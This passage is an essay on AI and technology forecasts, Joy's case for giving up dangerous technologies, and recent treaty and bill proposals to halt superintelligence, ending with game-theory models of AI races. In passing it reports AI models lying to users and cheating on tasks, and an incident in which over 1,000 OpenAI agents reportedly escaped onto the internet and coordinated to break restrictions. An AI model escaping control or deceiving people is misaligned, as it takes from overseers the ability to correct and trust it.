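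They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group it rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups while it grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, it would now be higher by a factor of 1.10/0.89, so the shortfall is

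1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19

or 19%. By the same measure it was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had, and the declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do the work for them, not to help them do it.

This does not show that AI caused the whole gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that the diagnosis in an earlier version of the paper was flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remains when they leave out technology companies or adjust for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. However, it shrinks when they adjust for education, and the occupations exposed to AI had started to diverge in some respects before ChatGPT existed. The gap is also larger in their sample, which contains few very small firms, than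 in national surveys.

France has a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations that AI can most easily perform or assist. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the effect at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Yet total employment has not changed significantly more at firms that use AI intensively than at other firms, because fewer contracts are ending as well. Suppose a company of 1,000 people used to hire 100 and lose 100 each year, and now hires 80 and loses 80. It still employs 1,000 people, but 20 fewer applicants get a job there each year.

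The Journal du Net headline *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* ("Remote workers are the first to be replaced by AI", 2026) is misleading. The evidence behind it is a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations. A fall in hiring mostly hurts people looking for work, and there is no sign of a wave of dismissals in the French data.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Young people were also being hired less in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a more general cause, such as a weak economy. AI may still have had a smaller additional effect in exposed jobs. The American study is better suited to detecting such an effect because it compares exposed and unexposed occupations directly.

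The lasting technological unemployment that Vinge expected has not happened so far. Young people in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind first, as Amodei expected. But even if AI caused the entire 19% gap, that would be well short of the half of entry-level office jobs that he thought AI could displace by 2030.

### Dependence on machines

Kaczynski's prediction that people would drift into dependence on machines can be tested only indirectly. Todd reports that by the end of 2025 people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks, compared with the 4% that most forecasters had expected. They were still doing the great majority of their work without it. The automated coder would be a much clearer sign of dependence, at least within one industry, because by definition a company would then find AI harder to give up than its own staff.

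Some people in the industry now openly discuss handing over more than coding to AI. On 25 November 2026, Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Axios also cited past remarks by Amodei about giving AI life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, both said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

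Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He thinks AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguishes an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but Kaczynski argued that people would cross such a line one useful task at a time. A hospital that lets AI choose a patient's treatment has delegated a task, while a health ministry that lets AI decide which treatments to pay for has delegated part of government, and there are many steps between the two. The dispute is evidence that some people who build these systems would accept a handover, which Kaczynski did not need to assume, but it does not show that one has happened.

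### Nanotechnology and engineered plagues

Joy thought in 2000 that the breakthrough to molecular assemblers was likely within 20 years. Chemists have built molecular motors and folded DNA into tiny shapes and simple machines, but nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that could copy itself in the wild. Kurzweil also wrongly predicted that computers would commonly use three-dimensional circuits of carbon nanotubes by 2019. Computing power kept growing, but the chips were still made of silicon.

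Nanotechnology has not arrived on time, which also changes the order of dangers that Kurzweil took from Joy. Superhuman AI has come before self-replicating nanomachines, at least in mathematics. Nanotechnology will therefore not have been available to help people prepare for AI. If these machines do arrive, AI may well help design them.

As far as anyone knows, no terrorist or army has released the kind of engineered plague that Joy feared. This is weaker evidence against him than it may seem. If such an attack had a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through the 26 years from 2000 to 2026 without one would be

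0.99^26 ≈ 0.77

or 77%. The quiet years count heavily against anybody who thought an attack was likely every year, but hardly at all against somebody who thought it was a small and continuing risk. Joy's claim that dangerous knowledge would spread has held up better. By early 2026, as the AI Futures Project noted, OpenAI had raised its rating of its models' biological capabilities to "High", and Anthropic had put its own under a stricter level of safeguards.

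### What forecasters are good at

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that AI forecasters have been much better at predicting technology than politics, economics or culture. Nardo's main example is Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*. It correctly predicted chatbots that would write notes to themselves as they reasoned, and it was roughly right about the size of the largest training run in 2024. But Kokotajlo also expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological worlds. The propaganda was much less severe than he had feared, and the division did not happen. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are also roughly on track, but its forecast about China's government was wrong.

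The failed predictions about virtual reality and nanotechnology show that "technology" is too broad a category. Forecasters have done best when they extended a measured trend, such as computing power or AI performance, and worse when a prediction also required people to want a product. Video calls, for example, were good enough for most meetings years before 2020, but people preferred to meet in person until the pandemic stopped them. Nanotechnology had no steady trend towards an assembler for forecasters to extend, and there was little commercial reason to build one that could get out of control.

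Predictions about governments and public opinion have been the least accurate, although most of the evidence for that comes from two scenarios with the same lead author. Kurzweil's predictions about the politics of privacy are an exception, but he was predicting that an existing argument would continue, which is much easier than predicting when a government will change its position.

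## What is the argument for giving up dangerous technologies?

Joy's timetable for nanotechnology has already failed, but only one step of his argument for relinquishment depends on it. He looks for safe ways to live with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, rejects those he finds, and concludes that people must do without the most dangerous parts. Joy does not number his premises, but they come to this:

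1. GNR puts mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, because they will need only knowledge.
2. Nobody can recall a replicator after its release, or an idea after its publication.
3. Moving into space is not an acceptable escape.
4. Defensive shields would fail, or would be about as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop.
5. There is no other realistic way to avoid the danger.
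6. Avoiding a serious risk of extinction matters more than the knowledge and wealth that people would forgo.

The conclusion is relinquishment, of certain kinds of knowledge as well as of the technologies themselves.

### Facts and values in Joy's premises

Whether small groups will be able to cause mass destruction is a factual question, and so is whether anyone could undo the release of a replicator or an idea. Joy contrasts uranium and plutonium, which must be mined and refined, with ideas, which anyone can copy for free. He is slightly too pessimistic about replicators, because vaccination campaigns had eradicated smallpox by 1980. But by then the virus had killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone.

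The claim about shields is also factual, and it depends on the timetable. Joy thought the new technologies were too powerful to shield against "in the time frame of interest". If nanotechnology arrives decades later than he expected, engineers will have that much longer to prepare. But extra time would not remove his other worry, that a shield might itself do terrible damage.

Joy makes a moral objection and a factual one to escaping into space. Some people had proposed colonising the galaxy with probes that copy themselves as they travel from star to star. Joy asks who would accept responsibility for most of humanity, who would stay behind, and he suspects that the dangers would follow the colonists. Yet a distant colony might preserve the species even if it saved nobody on Earth. The moral objection should persuade anyone who cares about the people now alive, but it has less force for someone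 whose only aim is to prevent extinction.

The weakest step is the claim that nothing else would work. Joy writes that relinquishment is the only realistic alternative he sees, but he hardly considers ordinary law. In a footnote, he cites David Forrest on strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, even without negligence. No company could pay for a destroyed biosphere, so in theory none should develop nanotechnology. That leaves government regulation, which Joy calls "not a comforting thought" without explaining why it must fail. He also has to show that relinquishment can pass the tests he applies to shields. If a small group needs only knowledge to use a dangerous technology, it may ignore a ban as easily as it could evade a shield.

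How much people should sacrifice for safety is a value judgement, so somebody waiting for a cure could accept every fact in Joy's essay and still disagree with him. Joy accepts that GNR could cure most diseases and lengthen lives, but he does not say how large a risk would justify giving that up. Instead he argues that people would lose less than they think, citing the Dalai Lama's view that neither material progress nor the power of knowledge is the key to happiness. He suggests that a society built on altruism is a better ideal than near-immortality through robotics.

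### Inspections, an oath and whistleblowers

Joy's plan begins with verification, or checking that people have stopped the work they promised to give up. He wanted to build on the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate of its own, and to verify compliance on an unprecedented scale, in computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to be open enough for inspectors to tell forbidden research from permitted research. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy, and thought new protections for intellectual property might make this openness acceptable.

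Because inspectors cannot be everywhere, Joy also relied on the conscience of scientists and engineers, who would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle even at great personal sacrifice. Hans Bethe, one of the most senior surviving members of the Manhattan Project, had already called on all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. Joy wrote that he himself would be morally obliged to stop making software more reliable if he came to believe that doing so made the world more dangerous.

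An oath works best against large projects, where many people know about the work and any one of them can report it. It would do little to stop the person Joy feared most, the vengeful biologist of *The White Plague*, who works alone and would not keep an oath.

Joy admits that this would be harder than controlling nuclear technology. In 1945 the commercial and military uses of the atom were reasonably easy to separate, and atomic tests produced radioactivity that other countries could measure. A laboratory that alters viruses to make vaccines uses much the same equipment as one that alters them to kill, and neither needs test explosions that other countries could detect. In Joy's view, the difficulty of verification is directly proportional to the difficulty of telling forbidden activities from legitimate ones. By that rule, limits on much of GNR would be among the hardest to verify.

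### McKibben's argument from meaning

The environmental writer Bill McKibben also wanted people to give up some technologies, but his argument does not depend on a catastrophe. In *Enough* (2003), he argued mainly against genetic changes that parents would make to their future children. McKibben, a marathon runner, thought that a runner whose parents had bought her a better body could never know how much of a race was her own achievement. He believed her effort would lose much of its meaning even if the procedure was perfectly safe.

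McKibben objects to the technology working as its makers intend, so better safeguards would not answer his objection. Joy similarly fears that people who download their minds into machines may lose their humanity. However, McKibben's conclusion rests almost entirely on a judgement about what makes life worthwhile, and parents who do not share that judgement can ask why their children should go without the technology.

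### Why the target narrowed to superintelligence

The campaigns of 2025 and 2026 have a much narrower target than Joy had. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, make the campaigns' starkest argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence will lead to human extinction if developers build it with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. Yudkowsky had taken part in Hanson's 1998 discussion as an enthusiast for the singularity.

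Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They explain that an AI's behaviour comes from an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers or set them by hand. Developers have not managed to stop current models from lying to users or cheating on tasks. The hardest problems may appear only in systems powerful enough to prevent people from correcting a mistake.

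This supports serious doubt better than it supports certainty, since a superintelligence that engineers cannot guarantee is safe will not necessarily kill everyone. The evidence is also mostly indirect, because nobody can measure a system that does not exist. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the book's argument to stress-test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a risk, because both its uncertainty and its stakes are so high. The paper notes that at such levels of uncertainty, theoretical arguments may have to replace direct measurements.

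Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt. They say many experts put the risk at around that level, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. The rest must have given a lower figure, but even a 2% chance would be far higher than the risks regulators accept from nuclear power stations, so people can disagree a good deal about the number and still accept the argument.

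The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 simplified the case into a demand that many more people could sign. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did tens of thousands of others. An open letter of March 2023 had asked only for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), in which Sanders's office summarises the data-centre bill, quotes both appeals in support of the bill's moratorium.

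The argument covers more than extinction because lifting the ban would require public support as well as scientific consensus. Even if every expert thought a superintelligence would be safe, people could keep the ban because they did not want to lose their jobs, their influence or, as McKibben might add, the point of their efforts.

### The draft international agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted a possible treaty for such a prohibition. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first executive council. They would have to act together because, by the draft's 2025 estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

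The treaty would limit training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

Further training of existing models would have a lower ceiling of 10^23 operations. People could keep using current models, and developers could still build specialised systems, such as software for self-driving cars. The treaty's limits are low by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that year, took about four times as many operations to train as the treaty would allow.

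Inspectors would enforce these limits mainly by watching chips. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so a hidden group of 16 running without a break would need

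10^24 / (16 × 10^15) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds

or about two years to reach the ceiling.

That protection would not last if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable, as Joy's argument about knowledge would suggest. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could interview many of them.

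Countries that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and finally whatever other means the coalition chose to disrupt their projects. The halt might last for decades. Conditions for ending it could include controls against misuse and a years-long record of success in alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement, people would lose some of the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They still think the alternative is worse, because one company or government that controlled a superintelligence could gain far more power than any inspector. They also admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such an agreement.

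### The American bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would start with one country. The sponsors' summary in early September included systems that only match human performance, but the bill introduced three weeks later sets a higher threshold. It covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A separate pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the draft treaty's ceiling. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

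The sponsors' immediate reason for the bill was a series of AI escapes. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes one in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. The announcement also notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or pause development if their safeguards fell behind, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to that promise.

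The bill may reach much further than its title suggests, because it also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists several, including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) notes that any one of the six characteristics makes it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system. One of them is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research, so by their account the ban would cover some AI already in use.

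Reason also objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do, whether or not it had done any harm. Joy could reasonably reply that waiting for harm makes little sense if nobody can undo it. The complaint about recklessness is harder to answer. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Developers often cannot tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so an honest researcher might not know whether a project was legal.

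Some of the people Joy hoped would speak up have done so. Cappelletti reported that several current employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Others who worry about AI think the bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that he could accept a pause of several years, but not a permanent ban by one country acting alone.

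In November 2026 Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. Such a bill would be closer to fine-grained relinquishment. But when an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which, according to Reason, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

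### Keeping the option to stop

Peter Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, argues that if governments wait until they are convinced, it may be too late. In *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026), he describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse. Two are better algorithms and entirely new methods that need far less computing. The other three are creating a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing it, and releasing AI that can survive and copy itself without human help.

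Creating such a model matters so much because others can then copy it and run it on a few chips, even if training it took 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Joy's premise about ideas also applies to these files, since even a company that honestly deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival government that no copies remained.

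Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep chip manufacturing in a few places, require companies to report what their models can do, protect whistleblowers and talk to rival powers, but he does not ask them to halt AI now. A government could support all of this without accepting that superintelligence is too dangerous, as long as it thought it might someday reach that conclusion. The drawback is that a system that can locate every large group of chips gives governments new power, whether or not they ever order a halt.

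It may already be partly too late to give up dangerous AI. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a directly harmful one. Reason reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Whether that counts as substantial help is a matter of judgement, and Barnett admits that nobody knows how to measure where the point of no return is.

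### Joy's proposal beside its successors

| | Target | When it starts | How long it lasts | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | The most dangerous GNR technologies and the knowledge behind them | Before a sudden breakthrough | No end stated | Inspections, an oath and whistleblowers |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | No date stated | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | None stated |
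| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research that leads to superintelligence | When the treaty takes effect | Possibly decades, with conditions for ending it | Chip monitoring, interviews, sanctions and disruption |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, its precursors and, for a time, other advanced AI | When it becomes law | Permanent ban, temporary pause | Prison, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
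| Barnett | Nothing yet, apart from untracked chips | Tracking now, a halt if governments want one | Left open | Chip tracking and reporting |

Joy relied on conscience partly because inspectors have so little to look for with GNR. Large data centres are much easier to find than a small laboratory, so for now superintelligence is more like nuclear technology, which he thought was easier to control. If a few ordinary computers ever become enough to train a dangerous AI, inspectors will face the problem he described in 2000.

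The proposals also differ on duration because they forbid different kinds of things. Joy could leave out any conditions for ending relinquishment because nobody needs a plan for eventually making a White Plague safely. Many people who want to stop superintelligence still hope to have its benefits later, so they have to say what would make it safe enough. The Statement does not name anyone to decide when scientists have reached a consensus, and its signatories could agree with all of it while some expect a halt of five years and others expect fifty.

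## Can dangerous technologies be given up when everyone gains from having them?

Every proposal for relinquishment, from Joy's laboratory inspections to the draft treaty on superintelligence, depends on rivals holding back at the same time. In 1993 Vinge thought they never would. Even if every government understood and feared the threat, he wrote, progress would continue. Each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also expected competition to defeat any attempt to build safety rules into a superhuman machine, because rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than its unrestricted, more dangerous rivals.

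Opponents of a ban on superintelligence now make this argument about China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as warning that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, the institute noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

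This objection is hard to answer if only one country halts. Even the researchers who drafted the treaty think an American pause would gain only about six months. But Vinge made the much stronger claim that the race would go on even if every government were terrified of the result. A government that expects the winner's machine to destroy everyone has little reason to want to be first. So his claim depends on how large the danger is and what each government expects the others to do.

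### Delay and permanent prevention

Vinge's argument also combines two claims, that nobody can prevent a technology forever and that nobody can delay it. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) carefully stated the first claim as the technological completion conjecture: if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Even if nobody works on a capability directly, researchers may stumble on an indirect route to it, or general progress may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

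Bostrom notes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with endless effort, or people might continue with science in general but never develop a particular technology that they could have developed. Joy hoped for the second, so using the conjecture to prove that he must fail assumes the conclusion. The reasoning behind the conjecture is still a serious problem for him, because as tools improve, a ban has to stop smaller and smaller projects, until one determined group can break it.

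The conjecture gives no dates, and Bostrom accepts that choices about research funding can bring some capabilities sooner. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) explained why timing would matter even if people were certain to develop every possible technology eventually. Protective technologies might arrive before the destructive ones they guard against, and society might become better at handling dangerous inventions. Even people who thought a catastrophe unavoidable might prefer it to happen after they and their loved ones had died. He therefore recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development.

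Bostrom has no such hope for giving up technology in general. That would require nearly all invention to stop everywhere, and he thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He also accepts that delay can't solve every problem. If a defence needs 12 years of work and the threat is 10 years away, a three-year delay is extremely valuable. But if attack will always be far easier than defence, the delay only postpones the harm.

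Kurzweil accepts that delay is possible, at least for narrow targets. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a mailing-list post, quotes his letter to the magazine, in which he wrote that fine-grained relinquishment would not solve the problem by itself but would give people more time to develop defences. Vinge came close to this view in 1993, although he called the singularity inevitable. He wrote that people are free to "establish initial conditions", just as small things can trigger an avalanche, though it may be unclear which way to push. Neither shows that delay is impossible, and most of the recent proposals are only for delay.

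### Separating useful work from dangerous work

Kurzweil again quoted Kaczynski to argue that broad relinquishment could not work. Kaczynski wrote that modern technology is a unified system, so people cannot discard the bad parts and keep the good ones. Medicine, for example, needs progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and an economy rich enough to pay for the equipment. Kurzweil agreed with him about this, but not about whether the benefits of technology outweigh the risks. He added that a government could not cancel nanotechnology as it could a single project, because many groups with different aims are making things smaller, and that trend leads to nanotechnology.

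Kaczynski's example shows that medicine depends on chemistry, but not that it depends on chemical weapons. Some dangerous work could be given up with little loss. Bostrom gives the example of research on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, which could make bomb material easier to produce. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for this, and thinks the world would probably be better off if enriching uranium became harder. Kurzweil himself would give up machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, so he must think nanotechnologists can do without them.

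The argument is much stronger when the useful ability and the dangerous one are the same. In 2024, Kurzweil gave the example of a drone that carries medicine to a hospital cut off by rain and could later carry a bomb to the same hospital. He thought it very difficult to usefully restrict any fundamental ability of AI, because the idea of general intelligence is so broad. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a similar problem with making AI less threatening to other countries. Dangerous abilities may emerge as a by-product of general ability, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. An AI barred from any research with military uses might also be unable to help with much beneficial science.

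However, a government can ban a technology even if it cannot separate the benefits from the dangers. A limit on the size of AI training runs stops helpful and harmful systems alike, so inspectors don't need to predict which is which. Relinquishment is therefore still possible, but it means losing the benefits too, which gives everyone who wanted them a reason to oppose the ban or break it.

### Driving the work underground

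Kurzweil also argued that a broad ban would push research underground, where it would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation". Terrorists and other irresponsible people would then have a monopoly on the expertise.

Secret work might escape ethical limits and regulation, but secrecy would also hinder it. A hidden group cannot recruit openly, publish its results for others to check, or easily order specialised equipment. It also loses the help of researchers who have given up the work. Joy feared small groups because they could use dangerous knowledge, which is much easier than discovering it. If a thousand open laboratories never work out how to make a pathogen more contagious, a terrorist would have to work it out without their help.

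The argument is stronger once the dangerous knowledge is public, because a ban can then stop work on defences without taking anything away from attackers. It is also stronger when applied to governments, which can pay for large secret programmes, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons after signing the treaty against them. In that case, a state with thousands of scientists has the monopoly. Governments are therefore a greater threat than terrorists to a ban on a technology that needs expensive facilities.

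### Surveillance, and how many people must agree

Kurzweil (2004), in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, went further and wrote that nobody could stop genetics, nanotechnology and robotics without "adopting a totalitarian system". He believed that a routine college laboratory could make a pathogen more dangerous than a nuclear weapon. If so, a government that wanted to prevent this by force would have to watch every such laboratory, and perhaps every student who had worked in one. Vinge also objected to enforcement in his own letter to *Wired*, writing that relinquishment was probably bad if it required "nonrelinquished enforcement", where the enforcers keep the technology they have taken from everyone else. An example would be a police force that used advanced AI to find illegal AI research.

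This is a good argument against banning something that anyone can do cheaply at home. But it applies almost as well to some of Kurzweil's own proposals. In his 2000 reply to Joy, he wanted police to use computer-assisted surveillance against people who misuse these technologies, and noted that intelligence agencies already monitored a substantial flow of telephone calls with software that detects certain words. If small groups can cause mass destruction, governments will want to watch them whether or not the research is legal.

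Scher and colleagues defend the powers their treaty would create by pointing out that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports of sensitive technology and restricts the publication of nuclear research, and that none of this has made it a totalitarian state. These precedents are reassuring only while AI research, like nuclear research, needs large facilities that most people never go near.

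Max More of the Extropy Institute thought relinquishment would fail before anyone had to enforce it. Joy had imagined humanity agreeing to it as a species, but More replied that the six billion people then alive "do not and will not agree" to give up technologies that offer them huge benefits and military power. He wrote that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, although they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He also argued that adding coercion would turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia.

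A treaty needs only governments to agree, and sometimes only a few of them, whereas six billion people have never all agreed on anything. Fewer parties make a treaty more likely to hold. Suppose that each government has a 99% chance of keeping a promise, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is about 15% with 190 governments and 98% with two. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to agree first and then use their influence to bring in the rest. That might work if only a few countries can build the technology. It would not work for an engineered virus, since a single group that refused to take part could release one.

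More concluded that cautious people should accelerate, because relinquishment by one side amounts to "unilateral disarmament" and only the most advanced societies can defend themselves. This may well be the best response if others are certain to go ahead. But if every side reasons this way, each accelerates because it expects the others to, even if all of them would have preferred to stop.

### A race between two countries

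A simple game shows when this happens. Two countries each decide whether to race for a powerful technology or hold back. In each cell, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B holds | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it captures Vinge's argument. It also fits Kurzweil's remark in 2000 that giving up technological progress in a competitive world would be "economic suicide".

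Now suppose that any race, by one country or both, has a probability d of causing a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. A country that races alone gets 4(1 − d) on average. Holding is the better answer to a rival that holds if

3 > 4(1 − d)

which is true when d is more than 25%. Once the risk is that high, neither country gains by breaking a mutual halt. However, racing is still the best answer to a rival that races, because it pays 1 − d and holding pays 0. The game now has two stable outcomes, and which one the countries reach depends on what they expect of each other.

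They do not need complete trust. If A thinks that B will hold with probability q, then holding is better for A when

q > (1 − d) / 3d

When d is 30%, A must be at least 78% confident that B will hold. At 40% it needs only 50% confidence, and at 50% only 33%. A greater danger therefore makes agreement easier if both governments recognize it. If one government puts the risk at 40% and the other at 10%, the second will race whatever the first does, and the first will then do best to race too.

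A score of 0 for catastrophe is too high, because it treats extinction as no worse than losing to a rival. If catastrophe scores −16 instead, a mutual halt becomes stable once the risk passes 5%. But however low the score, it never makes sense in this game to hold while the other side races, because the rival's race exposes both countries to the same danger anyway.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom describes how this could trap careful people. He imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1% chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and needed ten more years of study to settle the question. Their leaders would have wanted the world to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler might not stop for a 1% risk. In the game, a mutual halt is stable at 1% if catastrophe scores below −96, and many people would score extinction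 much lower. The greater obstacle would have been that nobody could check what Germany was doing.

The risk may also be hard to calculate. American scientists predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one lithium isotope. Rival governments would have to agree on the danger of superintelligence with far less theory than those scientists had.

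### A model of a superintelligence moratorium

Roussel and colleagues (May 2026) built a fuller version of this game to test whether a moratorium could be in a country's own interest. Two of them, including Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. In their model, a state either pauses, which removes all risk, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate for extinction in these surveys is often around 5%, though between 38% and 51% of researchers give at least a 10% chance of some extremely bad outcome.

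The decision depends on four variables. The capability gap, Δ, measures how far one state is ahead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1. The last variable, σ, is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence and whether anyone can. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

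P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A state that races against a paused rival gains a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ, where s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, set at 0.85. When the two states are level and σ is 0.1, this boost raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%.

Roussel and colleagues then work out how large C must be before a state prefers to pause. If the rival also pauses, the threshold is

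C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and if the rival races, it is

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

where P is now the state's own chance of winning an equal contest. For two states that are exactly level, these formulas give the following thresholds in the three settings that the paper plots.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Mutual pause is stable from | Pausing alone pays from |
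|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |

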